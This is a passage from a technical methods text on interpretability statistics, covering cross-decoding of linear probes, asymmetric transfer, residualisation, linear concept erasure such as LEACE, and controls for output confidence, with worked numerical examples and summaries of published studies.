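In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) fitted a probe for the correct answer to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, using only questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense. A probe that tracked common sense would score as well on these questions as one that tracked the evidence. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to 80 questions where evidence and common sense conflict, such as one set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe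 for common sense would get nearly all of these wrong, but theirs was right at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35–53% of the time.

This is good evidence that the probe didn't depend on common sense. The probe could still depend on wording, since words such as "cause" and "prevent" help determine the answer in both sets. Ding and Zhang ran controls for this and conclude that such cues matter but do not explain the result. They describe transfer only from the common-sense questions to the others.

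### The procedure

For two quantities A and B, a full test has six steps:

1. Choose matched inputs. Run the same questions for both quantities, or questions of the same kind and difficulty, so that a failure to transfer does not simply reflect different material.
2. Split by item. Put everything that comes from one question into the same part of the data, for both quantities.
3. Fit one probe for A and one for B on the training questions. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights without looking at the test questions.
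4. Score all four combinations on the test questions: each probe against its own quantity and against the other one.
5. Divide each cross-score by the score that the target's own probe achieves. For accuracies, subtract chance from both first.
6. Repeat the whole test with shuffled labels, and again with a probe for the most obvious confound, such as question length.

Splitting by item matters more here than in ordinary probing. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the value of A for each of a few hundred training questions. If A and B correlate at 0.5 on those questions, the memorised values will correlate with B at about 0.5, whatever the network represents. This effect disappears on new questions. Ding and Zhang kept each prompt and its reversed counterpart together for a similar reason, and Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the internal states from one chain of reasoning together.

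Here are four invented scores, all correlations on test questions:

| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probe for B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Dividing each cross-score by the target's own score gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 from A to B and 0.3/0.8 = 0.38 from B to A. A correlation between A and B in the data could produce these ratios, which might otherwise be read as substantial, lopsided sharing. If A and B correlate at 0.5 on these questions, and each probe's errors are unrelated to the other quantity, the expected cross-scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which match the table exactly. In that case, the scores contain no evidence of sharing beyond the correlation in the data, and the asymmetry only reflects that the probe for A is better. Multiplying the source probe's own score by the correlation between the two quantities gives a useful baseline because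 it takes almost no computation.

The shuffled-label test is worth running even when the chance level seems obvious. Ding and Zhang report that their real probe beat the shuffled-label control by 0.30 to 0.36. The real probe scored between 0.97 and 1, so the control must have scored roughly 0.61 to 0.70, well above the 0.5 expected from random labels on unseen questions.

Cross-decoding can miss sharing if the layer is poorly chosen. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue in a scan) that best separate apples from bananas when a person sees them may not be the ones that carry over to touch. A classifier with a strong penalty can give little weight to the voxels that would have transferred. Kaplan and colleagues suggest using separate data to select voxels that respond in both conditions. For a language model, this would mean using a separate set of questions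 to choose a layer where both A and B can be decoded.

### Fitting a map between two sites

Frozen transfer assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both sets of activations. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the method when voxels correspond across conditions. Human and monkey brains have no such correspondence, so researchers measure how similarly each brain responds to the two stimuli in a pair, then compare those similarities between the brains. CKA does something close to this. Two layers or token positions in a transformer are an intermediate case, because they have the same number of coordinates but a layer or an attention head may have rearranged the information.

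A probe w from site 1 becomes M₂₁ᵀw at site 2, where the matrix M₂₁ predicts the activations at site 1 from those at site 2, as with Sadeghi and Becker's maps between models. The researcher can fit M₂₁ by ordinary regression, which leaves every entry free, or allow only rotations and reflections, which can't stretch, merge or discard directions. In both cases, the researcher picks the map whose predictions are closest to the real activations.

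The map must be fitted on different texts from those used to test it. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, unpenalised regression can reproduce the activations at site 1 exactly, even when its inputs are random numbers. On those 1,000 texts, the moved probe would then score as well as it did at its original site.

Fitting the map on separate texts does not solve the problem if A and B correlate in those texts. Suppose site 1 holds only a signal s and site 2 holds only a signal b, each with variance 1, and that A = s and B = b. The signals come from unrelated mechanisms but correlate at 0.5 in a set of questions about confidence. A regression fitted on these questions predicts s as 0.5b. The moved probe for A therefore returns 0.5b, which has a correlation of 1 with B, so A and B appear to be perfectly shared even though they correlate only moderately in the data. A rotation wouldn't help,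 because in one dimension it can only keep or flip the sign of b. If the researcher fits the map on neutral texts where s and b are uncorrelated, the regression weight is close to zero and the transfer disappears.

Moving a frozen probe through an unrestricted linear map fitted by regression amounts to refitting the probe at site 2, with the original probe's scores as the target and the texts used to fit the map as the training set. Least squares fits each output separately, so M₂₁ᵀw is exactly the vector that results from regressing the scores of A's probe directly on the activations at site 2. The same is true of ridge regression with one penalty for all outputs. This transfer therefore tests whether site 2 contains the information that A's probe uses, in any linear arrangement.

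A rotation is a stronger test because it must fit the whole set of activations without stretching it. It can still overfit, since in 4,096 dimensions it has more than eight million free parameters, about half as many as a full matrix. It can also fail if the neutral texts barely vary in confidence, because they then provide little information about where the map should send the confidence direction. This is a real concern, since Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained much less variance on texts about the tested concepts than on neutral texts.

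A researcher can test apparent sharing by refitting the map with the texts at one site shuffled, and by moving a probe for an unrelated quantity through the real map. If the unrelated probe predicts B as well as A's probe does, the transfer is not evidence of a specific link between A and B.

### How the angle between class means determines transfer error

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives a formula that connects frozen transfer to cosine similarity. The derivation uses images of red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the mean activation for red squares minus the mean for red circles, let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes, and let α be the cosine between u_red and u_blue.

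Their Proposition 1 concerns a probe along the unit vector w = u_red/‖u_red‖, which classifies shapes using only the red examples. The researcher applies it to blue shapes after subtracting the midpoint of the two blue class means. If the resulting scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is approximately

P(error, red to blue) ≈ Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_blue is the standard deviation of the blue scores within a class, σ²_blue = wᵀΣ_blue w.

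After centring, the mean blue square is at u_blue/2 and the mean blue circle is at −u_blue/2. Projecting these means onto w gives scores of α‖u_blue‖/2 and −α‖u_blue‖/2. The threshold is zero, so the probe makes an error when noise moves a score more than α‖u_blue‖/2 from its mean, past zero.

Suppose the blue class means are four units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The probe's error is 2.3% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the probe labels most squares as circles and most circles as squares. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on a deep network trained on synthetic data and found that it closely approximated the measured error.

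If colour shifts all blue scores by two units and the researcher does not correct for this by centring, one class mean lands on the threshold. Half of that class is then misclassified even at α = 1, and the overall error rises from 2.3% to about 25%. When the classes are equally common, the midpoint between their means is the mean of all blue activations, so centring needs no labels.

The formula also applies only to a probe along the difference of class means. For any other probe, the same derivation holds with the cosine between the readout vector and u_blue in place of α. That cosine can differ greatly from α, because a readout vector can point far away from the difference of class means, as Mehrafarin and Konstas's did. The noise term σ_blue also depends on w, so a logistic-regression probe that cancels noise can transfer well despite a low cosine.

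For A and B, one difference would be between inputs with high A and inputs with low A, and the other would be between inputs with high B and inputs with low B. The same calculation then gives the error of A's probe when it classifies B.

Transfer may also depend on where in a layer the researcher records the activations. Yang and colleagues prove that each of two common nonlinear functions lowers α, and report evidence of this in the open models DINOv3 and Gemma 4. Removing nonlinearities improved probe transfer in both models.

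### What asymmetric transfer can mean

Transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Different protocols give opposite asymmetries for the same pair of quantities, so an asymmetry alone does not show that one representation contains the other.

Let A = s and B = s + b, so that B contains A's signal plus another. Suppose first that one site holds both signals, as (s, b). The frozen probe for A returns s, so its mean squared error in predicting B is 1. B has variance 2, which makes R² 0.5. The frozen probe for B returns s + b, and its error in predicting A is also 1, but A has variance 1, so R² is 0. The correlation is 0.71 in both directions, and rescaling the predictions gives an R² of 0.5 both ways, so the asymmetry came only from scale.

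Now suppose A and B have separate sites. A's site holds only s, and B's site holds both s and b. A new probe for B at A's site can recover s but not b, so its R² is 0.5. A new probe for A at B's site recovers s exactly, so its R² is 1.

| Protocol | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one site | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frozen, one site, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refitted, two sites | 0.5 | 1 |

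Frozen transfer works better from the smaller representation to the larger, and refitted decoding works better in the opposite direction. Calling a transfer "frozen" doesn't specify which activations the probe read, and an asymmetry can't be interpreted without knowing this. For example, if the first site stores (s, 0), applying B's probe, with weights (1, 1), to the activations there returns s and predicts A perfectly.

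Neuroscientists have used asymmetric cross-decoding as evidence that one representation is contained in another. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) discusses an experiment in which a classifier trained on brain responses to digits could distinguish numbers of dots, but a classifier trained on responses to dots failed on digits. The experimenters took this as support for a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots also respond to digits.

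Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck showed that a difference in noise alone can make cross-decoding more accurate in one direction than in the other. They simulated two data sets from a region of 900 voxels, of which 392 responded differently to two conditions. The two sets had the same underlying pattern and differed only in the amount of noise. When the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one set and above 0.4 in the other, accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher for training on the noisier set and testing on the cleaner one than for the reverse. This happened with both of the classifiers they tried.

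They also simulated containment by making the informative voxels of one set a subset of those in the other. Transfer was better from the small set to the large one. When the subset was only 20% of the size of the larger set, this asymmetry appeared even at equal noise levels. They conclude that an asymmetry is evidence of containment only if the noise levels are similar.

Their explanation is that many different boundaries separate clean data well, but one learned from clean data may be in the wrong place for noisy data. Proposition 1 suggests a simpler reason, which applies even if both probes have found the right directions. The cosine α is the same whichever way one transfers, so any difference in error must come from how well separated the target's classes are relative to the noise, and a clean test set is easier for either probe.

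The same formula reproduces the containment result. Suppose every informative voxel contributes equally, the noise is equal everywhere, and the small set has 20% of the voxels. The cosine between the two class-mean differences is then √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and the small set's difference is 0.45 times as long as the large set's. If a probe trained and tested on the large set has an error of 2.3%, a probe trained on the small set is 81% accurate on the large set, and a probe trained on the large set is 66% accurate on the small set.

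A weaker signal in all the voxels would also make one set a harder target, so a researcher who sees only the two accuracies cannot tell containment from noise. Dividing by the score of the target's own probe helps if the accuracies are first converted to z-scores, the number of standard deviations at which the cumulative normal curve reaches each accuracy. The 81% becomes 0.89 and the 66% becomes 0.40. Dividing these by the z-scores of the targets' own probes, 2 and 0.89 respectively, gives 0.45 in both directions, which is the cosine. Under these assumptions, a frozen transfer score that accounts for the difficulty of the target is symmetric, so it cannot show which representation contains the other. Refitted decoding is better for testing containment, although noise at one site can make it asymmetric too.

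Published results often fit the noise explanation. *Fear in the mind's eye*, a study of people who learned to fear seen or imagined stimuli, reports transfer in both directions in the right anterior insula, with a smaller p-value from imagining to seeing (below 0.001) than from seeing to imagining (0.018). This is the expected order if imagined stimuli produce noisier responses, as seems likely, but p-values are a poor measure of the size of a difference. In *From photos to sketches*, a classifier for natural against man-made objects transferred from drawings to sketches but not from photos to either. Noise explains this result less completely, since the paper suggests that the photos are represented in a different format.

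When cross-decoding works better in one direction than the other, Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, so that researchers don't select the better one. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also recommend reporting both, but would use the better direction to conclude whether the representations are similar. This is reasonable if the researcher knows in advance which data are noisier and names the direction before testing. Otherwise, taking the better of two tests at the 5% level gives up to a 10% chance of a false positive.

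### Remaining length: natural and synthetic text

In language models, the range and variety of the training data can matter as much as noise. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write in its answer. They used seven datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In two synthetic datasets, the model had to count up to or down from a given number. The other five contained natural-language questions, including school maths, competition maths and trivia.

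They then applied each frozen probe to other datasets. A transfer counted as a success if its mean absolute error was lower than that of always guessing the target dataset's median. Probes trained on natural text succeeded in 29 of 44 transfers, and probes trained on synthetic text succeeded in 2 of 28. Both synthetic successes were from counting up to counting down. Between the two kinds of text, 10 of 18 transfers succeeded from natural to synthetic and 0 of 22 from synthetic to natural.

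Merzouk and colleagues suggest that synthetic text lets a probe rely on a single feature that happens to determine length there, while natural text requires a direction that works for many kinds of prompt. The transfers from counting down to counting up support this. A high current number means that much is left when a model counts down but little is left when it counts up, so a probe that reads the current number would get the second task backwards. In all three models, the transfer error was well above that of the constant guess (184 against 118 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B).

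The amount of training data is probably not the main cause. The synthetic sets had 301 training examples each, while some natural sets had thousands. But OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems, had only about 500 usable examples for Llama. The probe trained on it still predicted better than the constant guess on both synthetic sets and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

Beating a constant guess is a weak test, and the margin varied widely between datasets. On MMLU-Pro, where the text is similar to OpenThoughts, the frozen OpenThoughts probe achieved 77% of the improvement over a constant guess that MMLU-Pro's own probe achieved. On counting up, which is synthetic text, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that dataset's own probe achieved.

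Absolute error also makes some failures hard to interpret. On GSM8K, the school maths set, the OpenThoughts probe had an error of 108 tokens, compared with 70 for the constant guess. GSM8K answers are typically shorter, so a probe trained on long answers could rank the positions correctly and still overestimate every one. A correlation, or an error computed after rescaling, would distinguish consistent overestimation from a real failure to transfer.

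The 72 transfers come from only 15 combinations of model and training set, so they aren't independent. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their pooled significance tests as summaries. They checked for surface features only for Llama on GSM8K, by predicting the total length of an answer from the prompt's length and words alone. These predictions achieved half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess, 8.2 of 16.4 tokens. Some of the transfer between natural datasets could therefore depend on similar surface features.

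### Transfer between 25 reasoning tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested transfer on a larger scale, using their probes that predict whether a pasted-in reasoning state leads to the right answer. They fitted one probe on each of 25 tasks and applied it, unchanged, to every state from each of the other 24. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful state higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. In each of the two models, 587 of the 600 transfers had an AUROC above 0.5.

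This success rate isn't comparable with the 29 of 44 for remaining length. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a probe whose output is far too high on a new task loses nothing. The average transfer was also much weaker than the count suggests:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Own task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Other tasks, average | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Other tasks of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
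| Other tasks of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Position control, other tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 |

After subtracting chance, the transfer score was a little under half the within-task score in each model. Transfer was slightly better between tasks with the same reasoning type, and this difference is unlikely to be a coincidence. When Mehrafarin and Konstas randomly reassigned the types among the tasks 100,000 times, no assignment produced as large a difference.

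States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could transfer just by detecting how far along a state is. For the control in the last row, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Each position kept its success rate, but the labels no longer reflected which questions had succeeded there. Probes trained on one task's shuffled labels and tested on another's were barely better than chance, so position explains very little of the real transfer. The control does not rule out other shared features, such as whether the preceding text has already stated an answer.

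Comparing each transfer with the target's own probe separates failures caused by a lack of shared representation from those caused by a weak signal in the target. In Qwen, the hardest targets were Causal Judgement, StrategyQA and Sports Understanding, where the tasks' own probes reached only 0.52, 0.64 and 0.71. There was little for any probe to detect, so poor transfer to these tasks is almost no evidence about whether they share a representation with the others.

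In LLaMA, the arithmetic tasks' own probes scored 0.77 to 0.88, but transfer was weak both from arithmetic to other types of reasoning (0.55 to 0.60) and in the opposite direction (0.55 to 0.63). Noise in the arithmetic data can't easily explain this, because a probe trained on noisy data should still work well on clean data. The three arithmetic tasks also transferred better to one another than to or from any other type. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic has its own encoding, which overlaps only partly with the rest. However, these are also the only three tasks with numerical answers, so the answer format could account for some of the difference.

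## Residualising each representation against the other

If A and B correlate across the test questions, a probe trained on one can work unchanged on the other even when the network computes them separately. Residualisation removes from B whatever can be predicted from A. If a probe can still decode the remainder, B probably contains something that A lacks. A failure to decode it does not show that A and B share computation, because residualisation removes the whole correlation, whether it comes from the network or from the choice of questions.

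### Three operations with one name

The simplest version works on the two columns of numbers and leaves the activations alone. A regression predicts B from A, and the researcher trains a probe to decode the remainder. With both quantities centred on 0,

B_rest = B − βA, where β = cov(A, B) / var(A)

In the three-signal example, A = s + a and B = s + b, so β is 1/2 and the remainder is s/2 − a/2 + b. Its variance is 1.5, or 75% of B's. The remainder contains more than b, the part of B that A lacks, because the regression only has the sum s + a to work with and can't subtract s without also subtracting a. Half of s therefore stays, and a, which is not part of B, enters with a negative sign. A probe at a site that holds only s and a would predict this remainder with an R² of 1/3, even though the site does not contain b.

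Another version changes the activations. If w is A's readout vector, the researcher removes the component of each activation along w and fits a new probe for B to the rest:

h_rest = h − w(wᵀh) / ‖w‖²

Subtracting UUᵀh from h removes a whole subspace when the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. In the example, removing the direction (1, 1, 0) leaves ((s − a)/2, (a − s)/2, b), and the R² for B falls from 1 to 0.75. This matches the 75% above only because the three signals are independent and have equal variance.

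In a real model, projecting out a readout vector may not remove A. For example, the readout for q from the earlier activations (q + n, n) is (1, −1). Projecting it out leaves q/2 + n in both coordinates, and a new probe still predicts q with an R² of 0.2, because the encoding direction (1, 0) has a component orthogonal to the direction removed.

The remaining version regresses one site's activations on the other's:

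h₂_rest = h₂ − (Mh₁ + c)

Suppose A's site holds (s, a) and B's site holds (s, b). The regression predicts s exactly and leaves (0, b), so the R² for B falls to 0.5. This does isolate b, because A's site holds s separately from a. If A's site held only the sum s + a, the remainder would be ((s − a)/2, b) and the R² for B would be 0.75 again. A claim that B "survives residualisation against A" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which operation was used and at which site.

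### Unique and common variance

Many studies summarise residualisation as a gain in R². For some target Y, such as whether the model's answer is correct, the researcher fits one regression on A, one on B and one on both:

unique to B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)

unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

common = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

The same split applies to two confidence measures that both predict correctness, but a small gain in R² from adding the second measure doesn't prove that it contains a second signal. Suppose Y is s, the signal that A and B share. A and B each give an R² of 0.5 alone and 2/3 together, so each has a unique part of 1/6 and the common part is 1/3. The unique parts are positive even though A and B contain the same signal about s, because a and b act as noise and combining two noisy copies of s averages some of it out.

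The common part can also be negative. Let Y be a − b, the amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the implied one. A and B each give an R² of 0.25, but together they give 1 because their difference equals Y. The common part is then 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. It can be negative because it is a difference between R² values, not a variance. This happens whenever two predictors explain more together than the sum of what they explain alone, which statisticians call suppression. Redundancy and suppression can also cancel, so a common part of zero doesn't mean that A and B have nothing in common.

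When the target is B itself, the researcher can compare a probe that receives only A with one that receives A and the activations:

gain = R²(B | A, h) − R²(B | A)

This is called conditional probing, which Shen and colleagues credit to Hewitt and colleagues (2021). In the example, A alone predicts B with an R² of 0.25. Adding the full activations (s, a, b) raises this to 1, and adding only (s, a) raises it to 0.5. The probes can be nonlinear, with the same kind used on both sides of the comparison. The gain depends on the choice of probe, and information that the probe can't extract counts as absent.

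Decoding B_rest from a site's activation can give a smaller figure than the gain in R² from adding that activation to A as a predictor of B. Suppose the site holds only s. Adding s to A raises the R² for B from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, but predicting the remainder s/2 − a/2 + b from s explains only 0.125 of B's variance. To recover the full 0.25, the researcher must also remove A from the activation, by regressing s on A and using the residual to predict B_rest.

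### Why both directions matter

For two single columns, regressing B on A and regressing A on B leave the same share of variance unexplained, 1 − r², where r is their correlation. When activations have several dimensions, the two shares can differ. In the earlier pair, A = s and B = s + b, A's site holds only s and B's site holds (s, b). Regressing B's site on A's leaves b, which is half of B's variance, while regressing A's site on B's leaves nothing. Someone who ran only the second regression could not tell whether the two sites hold the same information or B's site holds more.

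Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, applied residualisation in both directions to syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. For each English sentence, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntax vector, and the activations of its translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. They then projected one vector or the other out of the sentence's activations.

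They trained a linear classifier to identify the sequence of parts of speech, and counted how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three paraphrases most similar to it. The scores below are each the best over all layers:

| Vector removed | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax of a random template | 0.81 | 0.85 |
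| Meaning of a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax and meaning are only partly separable, although these scores make them look almost separate. They also measured whether sentences and their paraphrases have the same nearest neighbours. Removing syntax clearly reduced this agreement, and by more than removing a random syntax vector did. Removing meaning barely affected the corresponding measure for syntax. They suggest that syntax carries some information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

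The two measures of meaning moved in opposite directions when syntax was removed, so the asymmetry depends on the measure. One possible reason is that paraphrases usually differ in syntax, so removing it makes a sentence easier to match to its paraphrase. The attempt to remove meaning also left much of it in place, since the search still found 66% of paraphrases. The lack of effect on syntax is therefore weaker evidence that meaning and syntax are separate.

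### Noise in the quantity removed

Regressing B on A removes only the part of B that the measured version of A predicts. Suppose B is identical to A, but the researcher measures A with independent noise e that has the same variance as A. The regression coefficient is then 1/2, and the remainder is A/2 − e/2, which has half of B's variance. Half of B's variance therefore appears to be unique to B, although none of it is. A probe at a site that holds A can decode this remainder with an R² of 0.5, so successful decoding doesn't show that B contains anything A lacks.

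Noise of this size is realistic. Suppose a researcher samples five responses per question to estimate the chance that a model gives a certain answer. If the true chances have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, their variance is 0.04. The variance of a single response averages 0.2, so the average sampling variance with five responses is 0.2/5, also 0.04. With 45 responses per question, the false unique share would fall to 10%.

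Regressing the noisy A on B can reveal the problem, because it leaves only the noise e, which no probe can predict on new questions. A second, independent measurement of A makes it possible to correct for the noise. The correlation between the two measurements estimates the share of variance that isn't noise, and dividing r² by this share gives the r² expected without noise. Here both the share and r² are 0.5, so the corrected r² is 1 and no unique part remains.

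An incomplete measure of A causes the same problem as a noisy one. If A is "the model's confidence" and the researcher controls only for the probability of the top answer, any other sign of confidence stays in the remainder and looks unique to B.

### Linear erasure and its guarantees

Projecting out one readout vector can leave A decodable, so iterative nullspace projection repeats the step. The researcher fits a probe for A, projects out its readout vector, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until new probes perform at chance. This can remove much more than A. With the activations (q + n, n), the first round leaves q/2 + n in both coordinates, and the second round removes that too, erasing n along with q.

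RLACE, a related method, trains a projection of limited rank against a linear predictor of the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups both methods as predictive erasure, in contrast to LEACE, which works from covariances.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear erasure of a category succeeds, meaning that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equivalently, every activation coordinate has zero covariance with every class label. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the classifier does no better than it would if every input had that mean activation, in which case its guess would be constant.

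Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, and Belrose and colleagues show that the same edit is the smallest under every norm that comes from an inner product. It whitens the activations, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the whitening. For a single quantity the formula reduces to

h_rest = h − v wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀv)

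where μ is the mean activation, v is the covariance of each coordinate with A, and w = Σ⁻¹v. Here v is the encoding direction and w is the least-squares readout vector. LEACE thus uses the readout to measure how much of A an activation contains, and subtracts that amount along the encoding direction. For (q + n, n), it leaves (n, n), which removes q and keeps all of the noise.

When the confidence score is continuous, as it usually is, zero covariance guarantees only that no linear regression beats the mean in squared error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class means don't make every linear score uninformative under AUROC. Suppose every "yes" input scores 0, while "no" inputs score 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a random "no" input scores higher than a random "yes" input 75% of the time. Equal means over the whole data set can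 also hide differences that cancel between subgroups, so the paper imposes a separate constraint within each level of the task.

LEACE also leaves nonlinear traces of the erased quantity. If the activation is 2 or −2 equally often for "yes" inputs, and 1 or −1 equally often for "no" inputs, both classes have a mean of zero and LEACE changes nothing. Squaring the activation still separates the classes perfectly, and a feed-forward layer could do something similar. Belrose and colleagues argue that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary because networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces. A nonlinear probe on the erased activations would test whether such traces of a particular quantity remain. Erasing the quantity during a forward pass tests whether the model uses it.

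Erasing A also removes whatever correlates with it. Suppose a site stores A and B on separate axes, each with variance 1, and they have a correlation of 0.5 only because of the choice of questions. Applying LEACE to erase A leaves (0, B − A/2), which lowers the R² for B to 0.75 even though A and B have separate axes. Projecting out A's axis would preserve B completely, but a new probe could still predict A from B with an R² of 0.25.

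No linear method avoids this trade-off, because a score uncorrelated with A can have an R² of at most 1 − r² for B. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines, erases one quantity while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second quantity. In this example it could do so only by rescaling B − A/2, so a newly fitted probe for B would still have an R² of 0.75. To measure the overlap in the network itself, the researcher needs questions on which A and B are uncorrelated.

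### Fitting the regression on training data only

Residualisation adds a fitting step before the probe, and that step can leak information from the test questions. In the extreme case, the control A and the probe's target are the same column. If the researcher regresses the activations on A over the whole data set, every coordinate of the residuals has zero covariance with the target. If a coordinate's covariance is +0.1 in the training half, it must be −0.1 in the test half, assuming that the halves have equal means. The probe learns the positive relationship and does worse than chance on the test half.

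Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) found this bias when they decoded gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Regressing out brain size over the whole data set made accuracy too low, and in some simulations it fell significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression separately within each training fold. Dropping people to match the groups on brain size made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove people the classifier would have misclassified. A below-chance score after residualisation is therefore a reason to check the procedure before interpreting the result.

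Regressing one site on another can also overfit, because each regression has thousands of predictors. With p unrelated predictors and n inputs, an unpenalised regression removes about p/(n − 1) of the variance from the inputs it was fitted on, which is 82% for 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 inputs. With only 1,000 inputs, the regression can fit perfectly, as the cross-decoding maps can, so nothing remains and the two sites seem to hold the same information.

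On new inputs, an overfitted map adds noise to the residual. A ridge penalty reduces overfitting, but it also shrinks the predictions, which leaves some predictable variance in the residual and makes the second site look more distinctive than it is. The shuffled-text control for cross-decoding maps also works here, and the shuffled map should explain no variance on held-out inputs.

### What a probe adds to output confidence

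The control variable made a large difference in Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026). He trained linear probes on middle layers to detect tokens that a model predicts badly, and examined how much information the probes add beyond the model's output confidence. He measured error by the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

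Carmichael first regressed the loss on two controls, the probability of the model's top-ranked token and the length of the activation vector. He fitted this regression on training text and applied it unchanged to the test text. He trained the probe to predict whether a token's loss was above or below the regression's prediction. He then computed a partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, which removes the influence of the controls from both.

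In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, controlling for confidence and activation length reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Another passage of the paper gives 0.549 and 0.282 for the same model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%, with GPT-2 at the low end.

The square of 0.289 is 0.084, so the probe explains 8.4% of the variance in the ranked losses that the controls leave unexplained. If the controls explained half of the total variance, adding the probe would raise R² by only about 0.04.

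The result also depended on how completely he measured confidence. Also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, lowered GPT-2's correlation further, to 0.211. A control that could use any smooth function of top probability and activation length did not lower it (0.319). So the earlier control had left out other information in the output, not a curved relationship with the top probability.

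The most demanding control was a small neural network that predicted the loss from the final layer's activations, which determine all the output probabilities. At layer 8, a correlation of 0.099 remained. Carmichael interprets this as information in the middle layer that the tested output-side predictors do not recover. However, an imperfect predictor acts like a noisy measurement of A, so it could leave a remainder even if the final layer contained all of that information. In Qwen 2.5 7B, he increased the predictor from 64 to 512 hidden units, and the remainder stayed at about 0.13. The predictor's size is therefore an unlikely explanation, but too little training data could have left a remainder at every size.

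A missing remainder also needs checking, because the probe may have had too little training data. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, probes trained on fewer than 450 tokens per activation dimension stayed near the level that Carmichael treats as undetectable, but the remainder appeared with more than 600. Repeated fits on the smaller amount of data agreed closely, so agreement between fits did not show that there was enough data. Conversely, a random, untrained probe on Gemma 3 1B reached 0.213, over half of the trained probe's 0.388.

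The remainder varied widely between models even with enough data. In Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same text, three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended at about 0.10, while the other six reached 0.21 to 0.38. One of the three, Pythia-1.4B, had a correlation of 0.314 early in training before it fell. Two quantities that can be separated in one model, or at one stage of training, may not be separable in another.

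### Reconstructing activations from correlated features

Another way to handle correlated features is to predict the activations from them. Shen and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from all their features to each layer's activations, then refitted it without one set of features. The increase in unexplained variance (1 − R²) measures what that set contributes beyond the others. This measure puts features with very different decoding scores on a common scale.

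The two approaches gave different results for the speech model wav2vec2. Speaker identity was easy to decode from the base model, but removing it from the regression increased the unexplained variance less than removing either acoustic or phonetic features. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance in the top layers unexplained. Phonetic features contributed almost nothing there, even though a probe could still decode them fairly well. In BERT, a text model, removing grammatical features made reconstruction worse even when the regression still included word vectors. Grammatical category was therefore not just a by-product of word identity, at least as those vectors represent it.

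Larger feature sets have an advantage in this comparison. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the number of acoustic features, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. With 10 dimensions, it fell to 29%. Shuffling a feature set instead of deleting it gave nearly the same results, so the effects did not come only from having fewer inputs. Shen and colleagues therefore put more weight on comparing one feature set across models than on ranking different sets.

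This method measures how much of the activation variance A and B each account for, which depends on how strongly the layer scales each signal. It is therefore not a direct measure of the overlap between A and B. In the three-signal example, A explains 1/3 of the total variance of (s, a, b), B explains 1/3, and together they explain 2/3, so the common part is zero even though A and B share s. If a layer triples s, the common part rises to 0.24, although A and B stay the same on every input.

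### Residuals between layers

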